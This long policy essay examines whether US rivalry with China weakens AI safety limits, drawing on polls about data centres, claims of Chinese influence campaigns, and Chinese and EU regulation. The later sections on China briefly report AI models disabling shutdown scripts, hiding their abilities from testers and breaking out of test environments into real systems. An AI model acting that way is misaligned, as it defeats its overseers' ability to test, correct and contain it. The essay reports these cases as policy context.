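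The companies' financial interests could explain this outcome just as well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. Companies in that position have good reason to welcome audits, which reassure investors, and to dislike a rule that would hold back their next product. Amodei signed even though he had called for a slowdown. Even a chief executive who sincerely wants to slow down can't safely do so alone, and no one at the meeting got the others to commit to a slowdown.

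### Which fears led to limits?

The federal government acted most firmly when it feared that someone would use a particular model against American computers. That fear led it to control access to Mythos, issue the June order, require Anthropic to obtain a licence and demand changes from OpenAI. When officials described China's progress as the danger, they usually wanted fewer limits on American developers.

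One reason is that people harmed at home can complain. Banks worried about Mythos, and the Treasury, which looks after banks, led the response. Claims Journal reports that the plan for a new regulator was partly meant to satisfy Wall Street firms that wanted protection from AI-assisted attacks. The finance industry could lobby as effectively as the technology industry, and it could also make national security arguments.

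But where the harm falls can't be the whole explanation, because the incidents of summer 2026 also involved break-ins at real organisations and led only to a voluntary accord. The difference seems to be the remedy. Officials could keep criminals and foreign agents from using Mythos by restricting access to the finished model, which left Anthropic free to build the next one. That kind of limit can even look like part of the race, because it keeps a powerful tool away from China. Developers who can't control their own models, however, may need more time before they build stronger ones, and under the race argument officials should not accept that delay.

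National security can also be a reason to oppose safety limits when the military is the customer. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company wanted a contract that barred the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose", and when Anthropic refused, the government called it a security risk. The dispute did not depend on Chinese models catching up, because a government that regards AI as a weapon has reasons to remove a supplier's restrictions whether it is ahead or behind.

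State lawmakers are not responsible for equipping the military or enforcing export controls. California and New York wrote their rules to protect the public from catastrophic accidents and misuse, and have kept them through a year of federal threats. That makes the states the country's most reliable source of binding safety limits, although neither law lets officials order a developer to wait.

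## Does the national-security argument persuade voters and local governments?

State legislators and county councils have no say over chip exports or the armed forces, but they can pass safety laws and refuse building permits. How much the national-security argument sways them depends largely on whether their voters accept it. Polls record what people say they want, but an experiment that shows different people different messages is a better guide to whether the argument changes minds.

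### Experiments with the message

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told 2,000 Americans that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some people read nothing more, and the others read one of three short articles, assigned at random. A nationalist article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would end in a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

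Everyone then judged two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other called for cooperation with China on the dangers, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an account of the experiment by the research centre GovAI, reports that people weakly agreed with both. The nationalist article made little difference to either answer. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%.

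Most people didn't see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that even among readers of the Musk article, it was only −0.12.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT and asked about military spending instead of limits on companies. All participants, including the comparison group, had also just read that an arms race was under way. The experiment can therefore show that a nationalist article adds little to that news, but not how the news itself affects opinion.

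More recent tests of the China message concern data centres. In May 2026 the Rainey Center, a policy group, read eight arguments for data centres to 1,010 registered voters and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), the warning that China would "beat America in the AI arms race" ranked sixth, with a net score of +30 points. The highest-scoring argument, at +37, was that new data centres bring their own power and recycle water. A warning that Americans' photos and passwords would end up in China came last, at +24.

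Scores like these overstate the appeal of every argument, because people hear only one side and then report their own reaction. In July the group instead had 1,017 voters choose between pairs of arguments, which makes the average win rate 50%. Blue-collar jobs won 65% of its contests, the AI arms race 40% and Chinese data storage 39%, according to Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026). Neither survey had a comparison group that heard no arguments, so the results show which arguments voters like best but not how many votes any of them would change.

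In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between invented proposals for AI rules. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered.

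People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The rules' other two features mattered about a quarter as much. Americans, Britons and Germans had some of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too small to be statistically significant. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries surveyed where people didn't favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

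The proposals covered AI at work, in policing and in war, and the preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. If fear of a rival weakened that preference, the effect should have been largest in war. But none of the proposals' three features was a lead over another country, so nobody had to say how much of a lead they would give up for safety.

### Wanting both the lead and the rules

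In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72% answered 6 or more and 37% answered 10. As many people were worried about China becoming the leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. But respondents did not have to weigh leadership against other goals, so someone who gave it a 10 could have given clean water or child safety a 10 as well.

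In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that might give China the lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured such rules than opposed them. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but most also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

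These views are compatible. Some voters may value the lead but value safety more. Others may doubt that the rules would end the lead, and so treat the "even if" as far-fetched. Scott Alexander's estimate that testing and audits delay a developer by days would support that doubt. The polls can't separate these two groups, which would react very differently to proof that a rule had helped China.

The wording of poll questions also matters. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option included a promise to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who worried only about national security could easily have chosen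 it.

Sponsors that benefit from data centres get more favourable answers. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of opinion about data centres on Reddit, compares two surveys. Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment for data centres, reported in 2025 that 45% of people expected a data centre to be good for their community and 19% expected it to be bad. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 6% thought data centres improved life for people nearby and 30% thought they made it worse. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because opinion was changing quickly.

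The Rainey Center wants to help data centres win support, which makes the unfavourable results of its May survey more credible. It first told voters that companies might build in other countries, including China, if the United States built too little. Even so, 48% wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, "even if it means more data centers are built overseas", while 28% wanted to make building at home easier. That gap had doubled since February, from 10 points to 20. Republicans split evenly, 39% to 39%. When voters ranked seven priorities for data-centre policy, 36% put beating China last and 10% put it first.

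Power 107's *Poll* reports similar results from a June poll for the news site The Center Square. In that poll, 54% thought more data centres weren't worth the local strain, while 29% thought they were important for national security and competing with China.

### A year of falling support

Change Research asked about data centres three times in 13 months. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) gives these results, with support first and opposition second:

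| Where the data centre would be | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the voter's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | about 26% / 65% |
| Near the voter's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | about 18% / 74% |

Support for data centres kept falling while the federal government was pressing the race argument hard, including in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The argument didn't stop the fall, though support might have fallen further without it. The United States has the most AI compute, but in a survey of 15 countries by the research agency Public First, Americans supported data centres least, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*.

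Growing fear of AI can't easily explain the most recent drop in support for local data centres. In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). By August, local opposition had risen 12 points, while views on AI and its regulation had hardly changed (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*).

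### Moratoriums and ballots

In the summer of 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on permits for large new data centres. Regulators have up to a year to write stronger standards on electricity bills and the environment, according to an Atlantic Council article by the energy consultant Jeannie Salo. About a dozen other states were considering similar measures.

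Opponents of AI aren't the only people who want a pause. Texas had courted technology companies for years, but its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze approvals for connecting very large new projects to the power grid until the state completes a review, the Israeli newspaper Globes reports. The projects in the queue would need several times as much power as Texas has ever used at once, and most of that demand comes from data centres. Abbott hasn't turned against AI, but he wants the companies to pay for the infrastructure they need, so that residents don't face higher bills and water shortages. Texas would have had to hold some projects back whatever Abbott thought of China, because the queue is so long.

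President Trump took the other side, warning communities that they could end up backward and poor if they refuse data centres. He regards the local disputes as part of the contest with China.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Most were in places where a dispute had already begun, and voters sided against the industry on nearly all the measures. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. The measures restricted construction in different ways, and towns that hold such votes aren't typical of the country. But *The AI industry's biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots* (Meyrat, 2026) cites an Associated Press finding that about three-quarters of all midterm voters opposed a new data centre in their community.

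Support for bans in principle is harder to measure. A poll by the climate news site Heatmap found that more than half of Americans favoured a moratorium. But Caltech researchers found that about 10% of the people they surveyed supported both a national, state or county ban and a data centre in their own county, apparently without realising that the ban would block it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data-centre construction, but Congress has not passed their bill (S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House). Unlike most local campaigners, Sanders links construction to the danger of AI itself, which he has called an "existential threat".

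### What opponents object to

In June 2026 the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults to explain their views on data centres. Opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future, according to the institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), based on another June poll, found that 58.8% of people said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if a company proposed a data centre nearby, and 50.4% said the same of environmental harm.

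Some of the claims behind these worries are exaggerated. Globes reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited electricity price rises of up to 267% near data centres, but fact-checkers at PolitiFact found that the figure referred to wholesale prices at certain points on the grid, not household bills.

People seldom bring up AI safety unprompted, but it isn't irrelevant. When the National Security Institute offered people five possible influences on their view, including AI development, close to 80% said all five had played some part. The institute also ran an experiment in which people judged a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of a warehouse, nuclear plant or landfill, but use a data centre to judge the whole AI industry (*Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026).

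Other evidence points the other way. A November 2025 survey designed by Stephen Ansolabehere found that Americans judged data centres much as they judged other large industrial projects, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. When Change Research described data centres to some voters as powering AI and to others as storing and processing data, national opposition was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, with almost no difference for local projects. Most voters may already have connected data centres with AI by then, in which case mentioning AI told them nothing new.

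The strongest sign that safety matters to voters comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). It found that 57% would keep out a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38%, and 47% would accept it. The effect may be smaller in practice, since mentioning the absence of rules could alarm people who hadn't thought about it. Still, if even half of the 19-point drop is real, an official who wants data centres built quickly has a reason to support AI safety laws.

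### Would bans help China?

Salo argues that the United States could lose the AI race because of local politics even if its engineers stay ahead. She imagines a chip plant moving to Malaysia after a fight over a moratorium, and a military that lacks compute in 2030 because of permit battles. She cites figures from Fortune and the research group Data Center Watch, which found that in the first three months of 2026, 75 major projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or cancelled amid local opposition.

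That sum overstates the loss of compute. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a cancelled one may reappear in another county. Some projects would have been late anyway. Clark and Halsey (2026) argue in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that ageing power grids and slow connections are a far greater risk to the buildout than local opposition. Because chips are scarce, those meant for a blocked site can usually go elsewhere.

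If bans permanently removed a tenth of American compute, the lead would shrink by about two to five weeks, by Scott Alexander's conversion of compute into time. A single county's refusal would shrink it far less, and a one-year pause in New York would have little effect if companies built in other states.

If American computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, in line with chip sales, a complete national moratorium for that year would leave the country with 40% of the compute it would have had. On Alexander's scale, that would set the country back five to ten months, which could be the whole American lead. American companies could reduce the loss by putting their chips in data centres abroad, but other governments would then control the sites. The race argument is therefore weak against a town's zoning decision but much stronger against the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez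 bill.

### Is China behind the opposition?

Some supporters of the buildout argue that China is stirring up the protests. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" in May 2026 (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). On 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" of Chinese-linked influence campaigns (Portuondo, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, 2026). Six days later, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026).

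Chinese operators did try to influence the debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as ordinary Americans and generated comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In late August the social network X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, but only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy.

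The two disclosures probably overlap, because the unusual hashtag "capacityauction" appears in both OpenAI's list of the campaign's hashtags and X's screenshots. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the hashtag among suspended accounts and found 90 posts, all from January 2026. He identified at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). OpenAI also found little or no engagement with most of the posts. Its finding is credible because the company needs data centres and would benefit if voters distrusted their opponents, which gave it a reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach.

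A large influence campaign can still reach almost nobody. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterms, and 84% of their 705,864 tweets got no likes. In Change Research's polls, national opposition to data centres had already tripled, from 14% to 42%, by December 2025. That timing also counts against the idea that the January posts turned Americans against data centres.

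Claims about funding are harder to test than claims about bots. Lyman wrote *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI* for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. The report traces $278 million from Neville Roy Singham, a Marxist billionaire based in Shanghai, to six American non-profits. It also lists 21 campaigns against data centres by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, an American group with ties to a pro-China funding network. These campaigns preceded or accompanied ten moratoriums, one ban and four scrapped projects. To show that the party caused those outcomes, Lyman would need to compare them with similar disputes that did not involve it. Several groups that the institute named have denied any Chinese funding or involvement.

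A dispute in Prince George's County, Maryland, shows how hard it is to separate foreign ties from local anger. Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition after learning that developers planned a $5 billion data-centre campus near her home, and more than 25,000 people signed it. The Party for Socialism and Liberation promoted the petition and put its logo on protest signs. The county suspended permits and later passed a two-year moratorium on new applications. Meyrat, a conservative columnist, thinks the party's foreign ties deserve scrutiny but points out that elected officials made those decisions.

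The evidence was even weaker in Utah, where the investor Kevin O'Leary accused two local organisations of opposing his planned data centre on behalf of the Chinese government. Both denied it. NPR checked the tax records of one, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

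Linvill can't rule out that China is quietly paying influencers, but he thinks it doesn't need to. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, told WIRED that domestic groups and individuals lead the online opposition. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, Owen (2026) accuses Beijing of aggressively amplifying the protests, but expects its propaganda to make the buildout more expensive, not to derail it.

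### National gains, local costs

People who live beside a data centre put up with its noise and may pay more for electricity, while the whole country shares any gain in national security. One county's refusal also makes almost no difference to the AI race with China. A resident who fully accepts the national-security argument can therefore still reasonably want the data centre to go to another county. The strongest part of Salo's case is that if every county reasons this way, the country may build fewer data centres than most of its citizens want.

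Local payments address that problem more directly than talk of China does. The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, or 5% of the price of a campus like the one in Maryland. Judging by the survey answers, the rebate would raise support from under 20% to nearly 60%. People may respond differently to a real offer from a company, and 22% of non-supporters wanted more than $1 million.

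Federal officials see a different balance of benefits and harms because they deal with the rivalry regularly in their work but rarely have offices near the turbines. They may also start with different priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less than others did, and most senior officials fit that description.

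Elections can make national politicians respond to the local costs of data centres. In 2024 Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, praised a planned Google data centre as essential to digital life. In 2026, as a senator in a close race, he promoted a bill to stop ordinary Americans from paying for new data centres. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned the industry in a memo that if Husted lost and data centres were blamed, politicians across the country would avoid the next project, Globes reports.

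Besides the AI-race argument, the White House has offered voters its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which several large developers signed in March 2026. It is a voluntary promise to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need. In the Rainey Center's May survey, 61% of voters wanted Congress to make the pledge law and 15% thought the promise was enough. Only 9% wanted the federal government to have the main say over whether a community gets a data centre, while 48% wanted a local public vote.

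## Do China, Europe and the Gulf states also relax limits to keep up?

China has added safety limits since 2023, while the European Union has postponed some of its own. So far, this is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if fear of falling behind weakened restraint. China should then have relaxed its limits most, because it trails the United States by only six or seven months and could hope to catch up, and countries with no realistic chance of leading should have relaxed theirs least. The comparison is useful because rivalry with China is only one influence on US policy, alongside powerful AI companies, a president who dislikes regulation and a policy of supporting coal. Other governments have different politics and power supplies, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of rivalry from these other influences.

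### Is China racing towards AGI?

Chinese leaders describe technology as a contest. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, they promise to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*. They also promise "hyper-scale" computing clusters that run on cheap electricity. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced fields. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* calls this an "all-in embrace" of AI.

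It is much less clear that the goal is AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) says the plan is the first important national policy document in China to mention AGI, but the mention is brief. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy with an office in Beijing, reviews every reference to AI in the plan and finds only a call for "exploring pathways" to AGI, with no date or preferred method. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous. The government wants companies to develop industry-specific models alongside general ones, so it isn't relying only on ever larger models.

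Applications get far more attention. In August 2025 China's State Council issued AI Plus, a directive on spreading AI through every sector of the economy. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces the directive to the national AI plan of 2017. The goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026). Transformer reports that the directive doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

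Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported on 1 December 2026 that AI had reached over 80% of key industries and that the country had more than 30 national bases for testing applications (*China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026). Xinhua doesn't explain what counts as reaching an industry, so even minimal use might qualify. The 80% figure is better evidence of what officials want to measure than of how far AI has spread.

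China would have reasons to put AI in factories even if the United States had no AI industry. VandeHei points to a population that has shrunk for four consecutive years, youth unemployment of 19% and weak demand at home. Transformer notes that Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, a step that a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably need.

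People who think China is racing can reply that it lacks the means to race harder. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. It is hard to tell from outside whether a country is unable to race or unwilling to. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), far more than is common today.

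Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the interest in applications is older than the American chip controls. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, point out that the 2017 plan already tied basic research to uses in manufacturing, medicine and defence. The United States didn't restrict AI chips until five years later. Stronger evidence came after Washington loosened those controls, when Beijing held back most of the American chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and expected it to settle the contest for good, would probably have taken them. Turning them away makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and fears depending on its rival.

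This evidence suggests that Beijing wants to lead the AI industry over a decade or more, and that several Chinese companies want AGI sooner than the state is aiming for. A government with no deadline loses little when a safety test takes a few weeks, which makes restraint easier. It also means that China's present rules are a poor guide to what it would do if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close.

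### What Chinese developers must do

China began to regulate generative AI before the United States did. Since August 2023, any company whose AI service could influence public opinion has had to register its algorithm, pass a security assessment and keep the model's answers in line with "core socialist values". According to Abiri, a security assessment of this kind held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023. Regulators accepted the delay even though ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese companies were.

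China's rules on generative AI did make concessions to the industry. A draft from April 2023 would have given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final rules dropped that deadline and explicitly exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A laboratory can therefore train and use a powerful model internally without going through the security assessment.

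Much of this regulation concerns politics. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings may still help someone make a weapon, or break out of a test environment. VandeHei argues that the leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime, and cites a warning from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, about "cognitive warfare against China". The 2023 rules are good evidence that Beijing will slow its companies to protect its own power, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

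Other rules protect the public more directly. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement this year. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, one of the country's strongest AI companies. Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), regulators had softened these rules since the first draft but made them stricter for children.

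Of China's AI documents, the safety frameworks that experts write under the CAC's guidance most closely match Western worries about losing control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters said in the 2024 version that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

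The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, cites reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also describes signs that AI has begun to improve itself, and raises the question of whether AI could advance faster than humans can control it. Yet it calls promoting innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes that leave room for mistakes.

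These frameworks are not binding, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted of the second version, but it thought they might preview binding standards. China has begun to develop something like this for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. Officials have also started drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)).

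On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation that would cover AI from development to use. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, accidents and security flaws, but would get transition periods and sandboxes, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that in early December the industry ministry proposed a compulsory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard would stop manufacturers from designing robots that make users emotionally dependent, even though humanoid robots are among the products Beijing most wants to promote.

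China has therefore added rules since 2023 while making concessions to companies, but this doesn't show how well the rules work. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers, like their American competitors, have trouble controlling their models. China lets developers hire outside assessors and expects researchers to test open models themselves. Unlike Anthropic, it hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

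### Cleaner data centres and more coal

China's environmental limits on data centres are stricter on paper than any the American federal government has set. In July 2024 four national agencies issued an action plan that limits power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The limit is 1.25 for new large data centres and 1.2 in the country's official computing hubs. A site that meets the stricter limit uses at most 20 watts on cooling and other overheads for every 100 watts of computing. New data centres in the hubs must also get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources.

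Companies can meet China's 80% requirement largely by buying certificates from wind and solar farms, so a data centre may still run on coal power at night. President Biden's short-lived hour-by-hour condition was stricter in this respect, but it covered only a handful of federal sites, while China's requirement applies to the regions where the government wants most new data centres to go.

Rivalry with the United States has affected these rules in both directions. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the planning agency's efficiency guidance for chips in new data centres would, if applied strictly, rule out the H20, made by the American company Nvidia. That November the newspaper reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The subsidies offset the higher electricity costs of those chips,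 which need more power for the same work. Chinese officials seem willing to use efficiency rules when they favour domestic chips, and to subsidise the extra electricity use when they don't.

China is also building power stations of every kind. In 2025 it added about 315 gigawatts of solar power and 119 gigawatts of wind, according to its energy regulator. Two research groups, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, counted 78 gigawatts of new coal plants, which is more than the total generating capacity the United States added that year.

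Chinese provinces began approving coal plants much faster in 2022, after power cuts shut factories in 2021, and many of the plants finished in 2025 date from those approvals. ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of 2022, so the AI race is a poor explanation for the new plants.

Plentiful electricity probably makes it easier for China to keep its data-centre rules. VandeHei cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Officials in Inner Mongolia rarely have to choose between enforcing a clean-power requirement and opening a data centre on time. In Mississippi, xAI installed gas turbines on trailers because it couldn't get enough grid power quickly. If the United States had China's spare capacity, its air-pollution rules would come under less pressure, whatever its government thought about the AI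 race.

### Did American policy change Chinese restraint?

China does not appear to have tightened or loosened its AI rules to match Washington's. Its rules on generative AI came into force two months before Biden's safety order of October 2023. After Trump revoked that order in January 2025, China introduced compulsory labelling, the rules on companions and the guidelines on agents instead of loosening its limits.

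Geopolitical competition may still have stopped Chinese rules from becoming stricter. In January 2025 one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but the effect it describes wouldn't be visible in published rules.

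American calls for caution can also fail in China when paired with demands for tighter controls. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and urged Washington to strengthen chip controls on China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global" (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

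Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Chinese authorities released the third safety framework, which warns about self-improving AI. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). Chinese officials evidently shared much of Amodei's concern about the risks, but state media objected to a proposal that would have slowed the United States only slightly while cutting off China's chips. Paul Triolo had made a similar criticism in the Cairo Review in 2025, arguing that the chip controls were blocking progress towards shared safety rules.

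American models seem to have influenced Chinese regulators more than American laws have. Chen Yixin wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's models had done that over the summer. Dangerous abilities and public accidents in one country can apparently strengthen the case for safety limits in the other.

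China's proposed export controls on AI are the clearest example of a Chinese limit that grew out of rivalry. The third safety framework lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, alongside faulty or insecure components. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some model weights, source code and chip designs. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would cover models trained on data the government considers sensitive, if the models have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold.

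The ministry said the proposal was meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) instead describes the list as a catalogue of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. Companies already have to register such exports while officials work on the final version. The draft would ease procedures for open-source models, which have won Chinese developers many foreign users. Like the American chip controls, it wouldn't stop a domestic developer from training a model of any size.

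### Why the European Union delayed its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties according to risk. Since August 2025 companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A separate set of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies must check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

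In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the digital omnibus. It also proposed dropping the requirement that companies train their staff in AI, and extending concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones. Mills reports that the final law of July 2026 moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026.

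The Commission's main reasons for the delay were practical and commercial. The bodies that write technical standards were running late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The Commission also estimated that its digital proposals would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Similar packages that year loosened rules on sustainability reporting, chemicals and farming, none of which has much to do with AI. A general campaign to cut business costs therefore explains the delay better than fear of a rival's models.

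Competition was still part of the background. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. In April 2025 the Commission said it aimed to become "a global leader" in AI. This argument for racing is about prosperity, and one of the rivals is an ally. It makes businesses' compliance costs seem urgent, but it doesn't make each month seem a matter of national survival.

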